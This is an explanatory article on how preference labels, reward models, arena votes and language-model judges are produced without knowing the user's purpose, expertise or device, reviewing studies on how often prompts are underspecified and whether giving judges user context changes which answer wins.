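# Preference labels and evaluations collected without the user's deployment context

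## What do people and models see when they judge two answers?

Developers train and rank chat assistants in large part using thousands of comparisons, in which a person or another language model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. The judge often knows nothing about the person who asked, though which answer is better can depend on who that person is.

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" as an example of a question whose best answer depends on the reader's expertise. Suppose one answer says in three plain sentences that antibiotics kill bacteria or stop them multiplying, often by attacking parts that human cells lack, and that they do nothing against viruses. The other runs to 500 words, with a heading for each class of drug and bullet points on cell walls, ribosomes and DNA replication.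 The short answer is better for a ten-year-old, while a student revising for a pharmacology exam wants the long one. A nurse could want either, depending on whether she is refreshing her own knowledge or explaining to a patient why he isn't getting antibiotics for his cold.

How easy an answer is to follow also depends on the device and program that present it. Language models usually write headings and bullets in Markdown, which uses plain-text symbols such as hash signs and asterisks. Some programs display these symbols as formatting, which makes the long answer easy to skim. In a text message, the reader sees the hash signs themselves, and a smart speaker would need at least three minutes to read the whole answer aloud.

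Facts like these make up the deployment context, which includes the user's purpose, expertise, device and display, the earlier conversation, and the system prompt. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the conversation, usually where the user can't see it. For example, a hospital that builds a chatbot for its nurses can use the system prompt to state who will be asking. The six-word query about antibiotics includes none of this context. Malaviya and colleagues list three possible follow-up questions, about the user's background in biology, the purpose of the query and the level of detail wanted. Their suggested answers to those three questions alone allow 48 combinations.

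### From one judgment to a trained assistant

A preference label records that a person or a model judged one answer to a prompt better than another. At minimum, it contains the prompt, both answers and which one was judged better.

Training an assistant takes far more judgments than people can supply, so developers use the labels to train a reward model that scores answers in people's place. It is usually a language model adapted to take a prompt and an answer and return a number. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) explains that a higher score implies that the raters who produced the data would be more likely to prefer that answer. Whether the score also predicts what the nurse would choose depends on how closely the raters' choices resemble hers.

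The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise choices into one score per item. In the form that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, give for reward models, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Say the reward model gives the long antibiotics answer 2.0 and the short one 1.0. The gap is 1, and the formula predicts that the long answer wins 73% of the time. A gap of 0 means a coin flip and a gap of 3 means 95%. Only the gap counts, so scores of 12 and 11 would make the same prediction as 2 and 1.

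Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the winning answer. With the scores above, a label for the long answer has a penalty of 0.31 and a label for the short one has a penalty of 1.31, and the less expected label changes the scores more. If 73 of 100 labels on this pair favour the long answer, the best-fitting gap between the scores is almost exactly 1. Each score depends only on the prompt and the answer, so the formula leaves out anything else that influenced the raters, which the literature calls hidden context.

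Next, the assistant generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled four answers per prompt and used a penalty to keep the assistant close to its starting point. If answers with headings tended to win in the labels, this process can produce an assistant that writes headings, and it will also write them for the smart speaker unless the prompt includes an instruction not to.

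### Three settings for the same judgment

Most preference labels come from paid annotators, visitors to public voting sites, or other models. These sources differ in what the judge sees and in what is kept in the record.

| | Paid annotation | Arena voting | Model judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the prompt | Usually a stranger | The voter | Usually a stranger |
| What the judge sees | The conversation, two answers, detailed rules | The voter's own conversation, two answers | The query or conversation, two answers, brief instructions |
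| What else the judge knows about the user | Nothing | Purpose, expertise, screen | Nothing, unless someone supplies it |
| What the label records | A graded preference, often with a reason | The vote, plus counts and topic tags | A verdict or a pair of scores |

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA published the full instructions they gave their paid annotators, so we can see exactly what the annotators worked from. Their dataset holds about 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators. The prompts come from two sets of other people's chat logs, one ending in April 2023 and the other in April 2024. The people who wrote the prompts had received their answers long before the annotators began work. Three to five annotators read each conversation with two new answers, compared the answers on a six-step scale from one being much better to the other being much better, and gave a reason in 10 to 50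 words.

The earlier conversation also differs from the one the user had, because the team replaced the original assistant's turns with turns from other models. A user's follow-up may therefore be a reply to text that the annotator never sees. Wang and colleagues checked around a hundred such conversations and rarely found them unnatural, which is reassuring about fluency, but the text the user was reacting to is still missing.

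Annotators don't know who the user is, so under the rules they judge for a generic one. They should treat each conversation as self-contained. They should mark down a highly technical answer that "an average adult" would struggle with, if a much more accessible answer was possible. They should generally prefer an answer that lists, tables and other Markdown formatting make more readable, and major differences in readability and formatting can justify the verdict "much better". Length should normally have no direct effect, though in a tie the shorter answer should win slightly. Under these rules, the long answer in the antibiotics pair gains for its headings and completeness, and loses something if the biology gets too dense. That's a reasonable way to choose for an average adult at a desk, but annotators following this procedure couldn't know if the question came from a child or a pharmacist.

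Disagreement could have indicated that annotators had different users in mind, but filtering also removes some of it. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest verdicts on each pair of answers and discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that an annotator had missed something.

Other public datasets differ more in their rating scales than in the information they give annotators. Zhang and colleagues describe two of them. In HelpSteer2, annotators graded the helpfulness of each of two answers from 1 to 5. In MultiPref, four annotators per pair chose the better answer and marked the difference as slight or significant. In both, annotators based their judgments on a conversation and two candidate answers.

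### What an arena voter knows

An arena is a public site where people compare answers from two unnamed models, and their votes rank the models. The best-known one opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. Jung, Lee and colleagues note in *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) that it has been called just Arena since January 2026. It had collected over 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

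*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how a vote works. A visitor types any prompt, gets two answers side by side and may continue the conversation. The visitor then votes for one of the answers, declares a tie or rejects both, and only afterwards learns which models wrote them. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) turned votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula above, but gave a score to each model instead of each answer.

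So arena voters know the context of their questions, which paid raters don't. The nurse who types the antibiotics question knows why she is asking, what she already understands and what device she is reading on, and she can take all of that into account when she votes.

LMArena (2025) released a dataset of about 140,000 votes, but none of the main fields it listed records the voter's purpose, expertise or device. Those fields are the conversations, the winner, the vote's place in its session, counts of Markdown elements and of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and tags for topics such as mathematics or code. The older log that Chen and colleagues analysed includes a scrambled identifier derived from the voter's network address, which let them follow the same voter over many months but doesn't show why the voter was asking. The conversations rarely supply this missing context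 because they are short, averaging 1.3 turns in the data that Chiang and colleagues had in early 2024.

The site's operators try to recover some of this afterwards. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, a language model estimates whether each prompt shows expert-style reasoning, and it classifies roughly 5.5% of prompts that way. Another model sorts prompts into 23 occupational fields. Both use only the prompt's text, not anything the voter reported, so they can't distinguish a pharmacologist who asks the antibiotics question in six plain words from a schoolchild who does the same. Researchers at the data company Scale AI, by contrast, can connect prompts to their writers' professions. Scale Labs found that over half of the prompts that legal and medical professionals wrote within their own fields were highly difficult.

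In an older study, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students rejudge 160 arena comparisons, showing them the prompts and answers but not the model names. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. That is plausible, because the students checked facts with a search engine and took several minutes over each pair. But the voters had written the prompts, and some may have picked the "wrong" answer because it suited a purpose the students couldn't see. The study could not separate the two explanations.

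Still, not every arena vote is a judgment about a real need. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models, and *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a collection of conversations from the same site, includes a similar warning. Jung and colleagues found signs of this in the 140,000-vote dataset, where more than 1,000 prompts were bare greetings such as "hi there". Voters still picked a winner in 79% of those cases, though the answers often barely differed. Another 205 prompts were questions about how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", which people use to test chatbots. A person who asks this already knows the answer and wants to see whether the model fails.

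It is hard to say how much this matters overall. The greetings and the strawberry questions together make up about 1% of the votes. Test questions that look like ordinary ones can't be identified, because the data contains no information about the voter.

### When the judge is a model

A model judge is a language model asked to compare or grade answers. Developers use model judges to produce both rankings and training data. Wang and colleagues point to two well-known preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, whose makers used GPT-4 instead of people to label the data.

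A model judge has only the information in its prompt. In the context-free version that Malaviya and colleagues tested, the prompt contains a query, two responses and a request to name the better one or declare a tie. The labelling prompt in *AIR* (2025) adds the conversation history and asks for a score from 0 to 9 for each answer, with the top marks for a response that "excels in all aspects". Neither prompt has a field for information about the user. The model therefore gets as little information about the user as a paid annotator does, and it usually isn't even instructed to imagine an average adult.

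But unlike a voter's private purpose, this missing context is easy to supply if anyone has the facts. Malaviya and colleagues wrote a second version of their prompt that includes follow-up questions with the user's answers, and an instruction for the judge to check each response against them.

Supplying context doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well. *RMGAP* (2026), a test for reward models, states the desired style or audience in the prompt. One prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and a companion prompt asks for an explanation that suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A good reward model should rank a different answer first for each prompt. Three models from the widely used Skywork series averaged between 65 and 70 out of 100, often scoring answers as if the prompt didn't include this context.

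Models can also give too much weight to the context they receive. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on stored memories about the person, and the other did not. A model judge with the same memories predicted the person's choice 59.6% of the time, and ready-made reward models averaged 58.8%, close to the accuracy of always guessing the more common choice. These judges favoured the answers that used the memories far more often than the people did.

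The people were not perfectly consistent either, so 59% is not as low as it sounds. When ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later, they chose the same side 74% of the time where their first preference had been strong. The researchers tested the models only on strong preferences. A reward model trained on these people's judgments reached 72.8%, but it mostly measured the general quality and form of the answers, so the improvement may not have come from handling the memories better.

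## How often does a prompt leave out what a good answer depends on?

A preference label collected without information about the user does no harm if every user would want the same answer. "Paris" is the right answer to a question about the capital of France whether a child or a pharmacist asks. Problems arise when a prompt is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out something the best answer depends on. Published estimates of how many prompts are underspecified range from under 2% to 88%, and much of that spread comes from researchers counting different things.

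Malaviya and colleagues counted such prompts in the kind of data that developers use to rank assistants. They took 3,580 queries from five datasets: 2,500 from Chatbot Arena, 645 from AlpacaEval, 300 from ExpertQA, 78 from KIWI and 57 from MTBench. GPT-4o then sorted the queries into five types, and a query could belong to more than one.

| Type | Meaning | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Several detailed answers are possible | Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs? | 76.17% |
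| Closed-ended | Calls for one specific, concise answer | What is the capital of France? | 27.46% |
| Subjective | The answer rests on opinions or values | Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century? | 18.69% |
| Incomplete | Essential information is missing | What is the best team in the league? | 18.27% |
| Ambiguous | The words have more than one meaning | What is a transformer? | 1.87% |

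The shares add up to 142% because many queries got more than one label.

### Many good answers or a missing fact

An open-ended prompt has many possible good answers but may still contain everything a model needs, so the 76% doesn't show that three-quarters of prompts are defective. There are endless good poems about AI, and a model can write one without knowing anything about the reader. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) uses that example to separate the number of valid answers from whether a model has to guess what the user wants. Its example of the opposite case is "Which continent is the most diverse?", which has only a handful of possible answers, but the right one depends on what the user means by diverse.

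A closed-ended prompt can also leave out a fact that the answer depends on. Malaviya and colleagues gave GPT-4o instructions with one worked example, "best team in the league", which is labeled incomplete, subjective and closed-ended.

A second count in the same study measures more directly how often a prompt leaves out context that a good answer depends on. Malaviya and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro whether knowing the context behind each query would help. All three answered yes for 1,881 queries, or 53%, and the team then tested whether supplying context for those queries changes which answer wins.

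The two counts do not cover the same queries. GPT-4o labelled about 2,727 queries open-ended, so at least 846 of those did not get three yes votes. The incomplete, subjective and ambiguous labels together cover at most 1,390 queries, so at least 491 of the 1,881 needed context for some other reason. The antibiotics question is of this kind. It is clear and factual, but the best answer still depends on the reader.

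The 53% is still a rough estimate. "Helpful" is an easy standard to meet, and both worked examples in the instructions have the answer yes, which may have biased the models towards that answer. Requiring all three models to agree tends to lower the figure. The five datasets also aren't a sample of ordinary use, though 70% of the queries came from arena visitors.

### What users leave out

Malaviya and colleagues also listed what tends to be missing. Nine of their categories concern the answer the user wants:

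- focus, such as whether to cover the causes of a fever
- style and tone
- intent, such as learning a programming tool for work or as a hobby
- level of detail
- format, such as a step-by-step overview or a summary
- the need for references
- the meaning of an unclear word, such as Apple the company or the fruit
- the intended audience
- length

The other nine describe the user: expertise, location, age group, language fluency, interests, cultural background, profession, political views and gender identity.

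Many of the facts that matter are too specific for any such list. When a user wanted help with a first pumpkin pie, the models' questions covered dietary restrictions, the number of servings and the time available. When a user wanted to know how long a child would take to speak with therapy, the questions covered the child's diagnosis, the child's age and the frequency of the sessions.

The list doesn't include device or display. The nearest category is format, but wanting a table is different from having a screen that can show one. Malaviya and colleagues say that their list isn't exhaustive, but this gap would be hard to fill by sorting prompts. Display matters whenever an answer contains formatting, so its relevance depends at least as much on the answer as on the question.

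Researchers produced all of these categories, sometimes using models, without observing what users had left out. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what users themselves added. For two weeks they logged three junior researchers' conversations with DR Tulu, an AI agent that searches the literature and writes reports. When a researcher reworded a query after seeing an answer, they compared the first and last versions. In 176 of 203 such pairs, the last version added information. Of those 176, 45% added a limit on scope, such as a period or a population, 37% added a precise technical term, and 33% added a preference about the answer, such as a comparison or a format.

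These percentages can't serve as a rate for research queries in general, because the sample covers only three users and leaves out every query that nobody reworded. But the people who needed the answers decided for themselves what was missing. The 37% also suggests that a form may not fix the problem, because users can't supply a technical term they don't know.

### How far to trust a model's sorting

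Nearly all the large counts rely on a language model to sort the queries. Malaviya and colleagues used human annotators only to check the follow-up questions that models wrote for queries already judged to need context. They showed 154 of these queries to 251 annotators, with three annotators per query. In about 76% of cases, most annotators agreed that a question was important. This is decent evidence that the flagged queries needed context, but it can't show how many other queries the models wrongly judged complete.

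*Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (Sserunjogi, Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared a model's scores with people's more directly. It used 265 cases where a programmer had shared a ChatGPT conversation while proposing a code change. ChatGPT scored each prompt from 0 to 2 for context, giving a 2 if the prompt both identified where the change belonged and included evidence such as code or an error message. Two researchers scored 80 of the cases without seeing the model's scores. On average, the model's context score was 0.45 points lower than the score the researchers agreed on, a large gap on a two-point scale. If models used in other studies score context as strictly, they overstate how often it is missing.

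The people also found it hard. Before they discussed their scores, their agreement on context ranged from slightly worse than chance to moderate, depending on the group of prompts. Some of the uncertainty therefore comes from the idea of "enough context" itself, and a better model wouldn't remove it.

Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, had the same difficulty with factual questions. They tested how well ten open models could identify underspecified questions. The best model matched existing labels on 71% of 855 questions, and on 77% of a smaller set that a linguist had checked. Across four question-answering benchmarks, it flagged between 15.9% of questions (in TriviaQA, a quiz collection) and 53.4% (in FRAMES). If the model makes mistakes equally often in both directions, then even at 77% accuracy it would flag 23% of a dataset with no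 underspecified questions at all, more than it flagged in TriviaQA. The difference between the two benchmarks is probably real, but the percentages themselves are doubtful.

Some of the flagged questions don't depend on the user. One FRAMES question asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. The sorter flagged it because accounts differ on how Franz Liszt's father died, but knowing who is asking won't resolve that disagreement.

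The definition of ambiguity can change the result even more than the sorter does. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) cites a finding from the 2020 dataset AmbigQA that over half of natural questions are ambiguous. GPT-4o found ambiguity in only 1.87% of the queries that Malaviya and colleagues gave it. But as Huang and colleagues note, AmbigQA's annotators had to use Wikipedia to list every plausible answer. By that standard, a question about when the First World War broke out is ambiguous, because it could mean the political or the military start. GPT-4o was instructed to label a query ambiguous only if it would leave a reader confused about what the user is asking, and the war question would confuse few people.

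*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) draws the line differently. An ambiguous request could pose more than one problem, while an underspecified request poses a clear problem but lacks something needed to solve it. The antibiotics question is underspecified in this sense, so a low count of ambiguous prompts doesn't show that few prompts leave out needed information.

### Arena votes and chat logs

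Search Arena is a version of the arena for models that can search the web. Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, had GPT-4.1 rate the queries in 5,103 of its single-question comparisons from 0 to 10 on eight qualities. They counted 631 queries as incomplete (12%), 601 as subjective (12%) and 196 as ambiguous (4%).

These figures are undercounts, because each query counted only toward the category in which it scored highest, and only if that score was at least seven. A query that scored 9 for needing a lot of knowledge and 8 for incompleteness did not count as incomplete. More than a third of the queries fell into no category. Given this undercounting, the 12% is quite compatible with the 18% that Malaviya and colleagues found.

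One of the ambiguous queries was the single word "Potatoes". One model wrote about the history and nutritional value of potatoes, and the other wrote about varieties and cooking methods. The voter chose the second answer, but an automatic score based on how many relevant facts each answer contained was higher for the first. Both answers were relevant, and only the voter knew which subject they wanted.

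Figures from logs of private chats are higher. Kirsten and colleagues had GPT-4o label 500 questions from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. It marked more than 75% as underspecified and 75% as having more than one valid answer, though not necessarily the same questions.

Kirsten and colleagues kept only English queries of 15 to 100 characters that end in a question mark, which makes a high figure more likely. These criteria exclude, for example, a prompt that includes a pasted contract and asks for three sentences that a client could follow. The 75% is a reasonable estimate for short questions, which are common, but not for everything people type into a chatbot.

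Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, drew a larger sample of queries from the same log, each up to 200 characters long. GPT-4o classified 26,070 of the 37,426 queries (70%) as open-ended and 8,817 as closed-ended. The 70% figure is close to the 76% from Malaviya and colleagues and has the same limitation.

### Developers' prompts and benchmark prompts

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 real requests to coding agents with 1,229 problems from two versions of SWE-bench, a standard test built from GitHub bug reports and feature requests. It counted a request as sparse if it contained only a statement of the problem, perhaps with a link or a date. By this measure, 88% of the real requests were sparse, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems.

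The real requests come from *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of sessions by open-source developers who chose to install a logging tool, so the requests may not resemble those made inside companies. Kim and colleagues also used only the first request in each session, and a developer can fill gaps later. Some of the context may already be in a file of standing instructions for the coding agent. Li and Kashiwa studied 2,303 of these developer-written files in *Agent READMEs* (2025). About 76% covered test procedures, but only 14.8% mentioned security and 14.5% performance.

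Kim and colleagues then measured how the missing information affects performance. They gave seven models the same 381 tasks in the original wording and in sparse, casual wording like that of real users. With the sparse wording, the share of tasks solved fell by 6.4 percentage points on average. For bug fixes, stating the desired behaviour raised success by about 8 points, while steps to reproduce the bug and details of the software environment made no measurable difference. A prompt can therefore leave out a lot with little effect on success, as long as it includes the one or two facts that matter. Only 5% of the real requests included the most useful facts.

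Ehsani, Pathak and Chatterjee (2025), in *Towards Detecting Prompt Knowledge Gaps for Improved LLM-guided Issue Resolution*, labeled by hand 433 conversations that developers had with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 about GitHub issues. They found gaps such as missing context or unclear instructions in 44.6% of prompts where the issue was still open, compared with 12.6% where it was closed. The gaps need not be the cause, since hard issues may both stay open longer and be harder to describe.

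Chat benchmarks differ from real traffic partly by design. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built the 500-prompt test Arena-Hard-Auto from 200,000 arena prompts. GPT-4-Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, including whether it asked for a well-defined output without ambiguity, and the team discarded every prompt with fewer than six of them. Jiang and colleagues reworded ambiguous queries to make them clearer. Both choices make models easier to compare, but they remove some of the prompts on which knowing the user would matter most.

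Still, models sometimes meet needs that the prompt leaves out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements for three kinds of application, such as a travel adviser, and wrote prompts that each left out about half of the relevant ones. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, but 22.9% for those that apply only in certain situations, such as a warning about the weather.

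Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, and newer models may be better at guessing unstated requirements. But they deliberately chose requirements that many developers would share, and those are the easiest to guess. A model that has learned to open with a summary because most people like one will also open with one for a reader who doesn't.

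## Does telling the judge about the user change which answer wins?

Several research teams have tested whether missing context leads judges to pick the wrong answer by showing them a description of the user. The description often changes the verdict of language model judges. Evidence from human judges is much more limited, and in the largest human test, the overall winners changed only when the models had also written their answers for that user.

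An evaluation can give the user's context to the judge alone or to the models as well. Suppose the judge learns that the antibiotics question comes from a ten-year-old, then chooses between two answers that the models wrote without knowing who was asking. If the verdict changes, the existing label was wrong for that child. If the models also learn about the child and write two new answers, a different winner may only mean that one model is better at writing for children. Summaries of this research tend to conflate the two effects.

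### An invented user for each question

Malaviya and colleagues ran the main experiment on the 1,881 queries that three models agreed needed context. The datasets contained no facts about the people who wrote the queries, so the team invented them.

The same three models wrote up to ten follow-up questions per query, each with a set of plausible answers. A useful follow-up to "Is coffee good for you?" is whether the user has high blood pressure. For each query, the team picked one model's list at random and kept only the questions that all three models marked as important. GPT-4o then chose one answer to each question so that the answers described one consistent user. The contexts averaged 9.32 questions out of a possible ten, so the filter can't have removed many.

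Human annotators were stricter and rejected about a quarter of the questions, so roughly two of the nine facts in a typical context may not have mattered much. They were more satisfied with the answer sets, judging about 90% realistic, 80% diverse enough to call for different responses, and 75% complete. But they checked the lists of possible answers, not the user contexts that GPT-4o assembled from them.

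These invented users are plausible, but they reveal far more than real users tend to. A nurse might mention her job and why she is asking, but the judges in this experiment learned nine things about her.

### Context for the judge, or for the models too

The experiment had three settings. With no context, the models answered the bare query, and the judges saw only the query and two answers. With context for the judge only, the models still answered the bare query, but the judges also read the invented context. With context for both, the models and the judges received the same context.

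Malaviya and colleagues compared three pairs of models that were adjacent in the Chatbot Arena ranking at the time, such as GPT-4o (third) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (fourth). Adjacent models are closely matched, so a modest change in the verdicts can change which model wins. All six models date from 2024, and their relative quality is now only of historical interest.

For the human part, three people rated every pair in every setting on each of 100 queries, for a total of 2,700 ratings. The raters first completed a training task and could skip queries on unfamiliar topics. For the model part, five models judged each pair, and no model judged its own answers.

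The table gives the percentage of queries that each model won by majority vote, with the first-named model's share first. The remainder are ties.

| Pair | Judges | No context | Judge only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40.2 / 48.8 | 40.9 / 50.5 | 52.8 / 33.0 |
| | Models | 39.1 / 53.0 | 53.7 / 46.0 | 68.1 / 31.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | People | 58.8 / 37.5 | 45.9 / 36.5 | 55.6 / 24.4 |
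| | Models | 47.4 / 47.1 | 44.9 / 54.6 | 75.3 / 24.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 38.8 / 54.1 | 36.7 / 50.0 | 49.4 / 34.5 |
| | Models | 55.2 / 39.2 | 46.7 / 52.9 | 63.9 / 35.9 |

When only the judge had context, the model judges' winner changed in all three pairs. Claude had led Llama by just 0.3 points, so calling that result a change of winner overstates it. The human majority's winner did not change in any pair.

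When both the judges and the answering models had the user's context, the human majority switched to GPT-4o in one pair and to Gemma in another. In the third pair, Claude's lead over Llama grew from 21 points to 31. The model judges picked the same three winners as the human judges, but they had also preferred Claude and Gemma when neither the judges nor the answering models had context.

With human judges, the reversals appeared only when the answers changed. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o and Gemma were better than their rivals at following a list of nine requirements. This result is useful to a developer who plans to describe the users in a system prompt. It doesn't show that the labels in an existing dataset are wrong, because the models wrote the answers in that dataset without the context.

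The human samples are too small to rule out an effect of context, though. Each human percentage is based on 80 to 93 queries, after the team dropped those without a clear majority. GPT-4o won 33 comparisons and lost 40 when the judges saw no context, and won 38 and lost 47 when they did. Leaving out ties, GPT-4o's share of the wins stayed at 45%, Gemma's stayed at 42%, and Claude's fell from 61% to 56%. Each of those changes has a margin of error of roughly 16 points. With model judges, the shares moved by 5 to 12 points, so an effect of the same size among people could easily have gone unnoticed.

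Win rates can also hide changes in individual labels. If context moves 30 verdicts from GPT-4o to Gemini and another 30 from Gemini to GPT-4o, 60 labels change but the totals stay the same. A reward model learns from the individual labels, so the number of changed labels matters more for training than the ranking does. The published totals don't include that number.

Even a direct count of changed labels would need a baseline, since people also change their minds without learning anything new. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*'s repeat test, people chose the same side again only 58.6% of the time when their first preference had been slight.

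### Do judges agree more when they know the user?

If context gives judges a shared standard, they should agree with each other more often. Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of judgments that match the majority verdict on the same query. If all three judgments match, agreement is 100%, and if only two match, it is about 67%.

| Pair | Judges | No context | Judge only | Both |
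|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| | Models | 68.0% | 78.3% | 74.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | People | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| | Models | 64.0% | 74.6% | 74.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| | Models | 73.2% | 81.0% | 75.9% |

All six gains for model judges were statistically significant. Of the six gains for people, only the 8.7-point gain for Claude against Llama with context in both places was significant. In a 2025 summary for the Allen Institute for AI, Malaviya and colleagues wrote that context significantly improved agreement among both people and models by 3 to 10 points. That fairly describes the results for model judges but overstates those for people.

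Human agreement was also weaker than its range of 66% to 76% suggests, because three people who chose at random between the two answers and a tie would score 63% on this measure, and 75% if they never chose a tie. So these raters often disagreed even after reading nine facts about the same user, which means a missing user description can't be the only reason annotators disagree.

Another analysis in the paper seems to show a much larger effect, but it is poor evidence about human judges. It covers only the queries where one answer satisfied more of the follow-up answers than the other did, and it reports agreement of 77% to 83% when the judges had context. The caption attributes these figures to human judges, but the no-context row matches the model judges' figures in the table above to the second decimal. At least that row must be wrong, and it also covers all the queries instead of the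 selected ones.

### The judges' instructions changed too

Model judges with context also had a new instruction to choose the response that "incorporates more of the constraints from the context". Similarly, before giving an overall preference, the human raters marked whether each response satisfied each follow-up answer, about 19 marks for an average query.

The experiment therefore changed both what the judges knew and how they were supposed to decide. A judge that counts satisfied requirements will prefer an answer that meets seven minor ones over an answer that meets six, even if the first answer misses the requirement the user cares about most. With context, ties among model judges fell from between 6% and 8% to below 1%, as you'd expect if small differences in a count decided the outcome. Among people, ties became more common in five of the six comparisons. Malaviya and colleagues suggest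 that people see little reason to prefer one of two answers that both fit the user well, while model judges pick up small differences in how much of the context each answer covers.

The same problem affects the reasons judges gave. GPT-4o sorted the written justifications into those about surface qualities, such as style, formatting, tone and length, and those about content, such as correctness, relevance and fit with the context. The share about surface qualities was 5 to 7 percentage points lower when the judges had context. Malaviya and colleagues take this as a sign that context makes judges rely less on style.

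That may be true, but some of the fall would have happened anyway, because judges can't cite fit with a context they haven't seen. The instructions also told model judges to mention which parts of the context the winning response had handled better. Given both, a fall of 5 to 7 points is modest. The two categories can also overlap, because many of the invented users specified a length or a format. If the user asked for two sentences, for example, a judge has a good reason to prefer the shorter answer.

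### The same answers for different users

Malaviya and colleagues paired each query with only one invented user, so their experiment can't show whether a different user would have wanted the other answer. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, tested this with 100 short programming exercises. They kept the problems and answers the same and had model judges choose on behalf of four invented users, from a beginner to an advanced developer.

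If only one answer passed the exercise's tests, it won automatically. Otherwise the judges compared the answers on qualities such as clarity and fit with the user's workflow, and each user's description determined how much each quality counted. The table shows how often the first-named model won.

| Pair | Beginner | Intermediate | AI researcher | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 / GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
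| GPT-5.1 / GPT-4o | 9% | 16% | 63% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro / Gemma 3 4B | 48% | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B / Qwen3-14B | 54% | 62% | 53% | 38% |

GPT-5.1 tended to give a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model, explained its work like a tutor. The judges almost always chose GPT-OSS-20B's answer for the beginner and GPT-5.1's for the advanced developer. Every judge in the study was told about the user, but if a judge had chosen without that information, either choice would usually have been wrong for one of these two users.

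The contrast is probably sharper than it would be among real programmers. The researchers wrote the four user descriptions themselves and included what each user likes in an answer, so the judges didn't have to work out what a beginner needs. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, whose answers were being compared, also served as judges. That could favour one of them overall, but it's hard to see how it would produce opposite results for beginners and experts.

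Itzhak and colleagues checked the model judges against six graduate students, who also chose on behalf of the beginner and the advanced developer. On 24 comparisons that used the original problems, the students agreed with the model judges 89% of the time. This is encouraging, but the team had selected short comparisons on which at least two model judges agreed. The students were also playing a role, and actual beginners may not want what a graduate student thinks they want.

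The study also shows that telling the answering model about the user can change which answer wins. When the team rewrote the exercises to reflect the beginner's situation and preferences, GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-OSS-20B for that user rose from 3% to 77%, compared with 6% after neutral rewording. GPT-5.1 could write for a beginner but didn't do so without being told. The students' check can't confirm the 77%, because it included only eight comparisons with rewritten exercises, and agreement on those was low.

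Safety ratings show the same pattern as these verdicts. For *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability, considering factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 then rated the same advice on a seven-point safety scale, first for a generic user and then for the person in the profile.

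The same advice scored about 5 (safe) for the generic user, about 3 (somewhat unsafe) for highly vulnerable people, and 5 or 6 for people with low vulnerability. The team changed the judge's instructions only slightly when it added the profile, so the new information probably explains more of the difference here than in the experiment with follow-up questions.

But a lower score doesn't necessarily change which answer wins. If two pieces of advice both drop from 5 to 3, they are still tied. Kempermann and colleagues didn't compare o3's ratings with those of human experts, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

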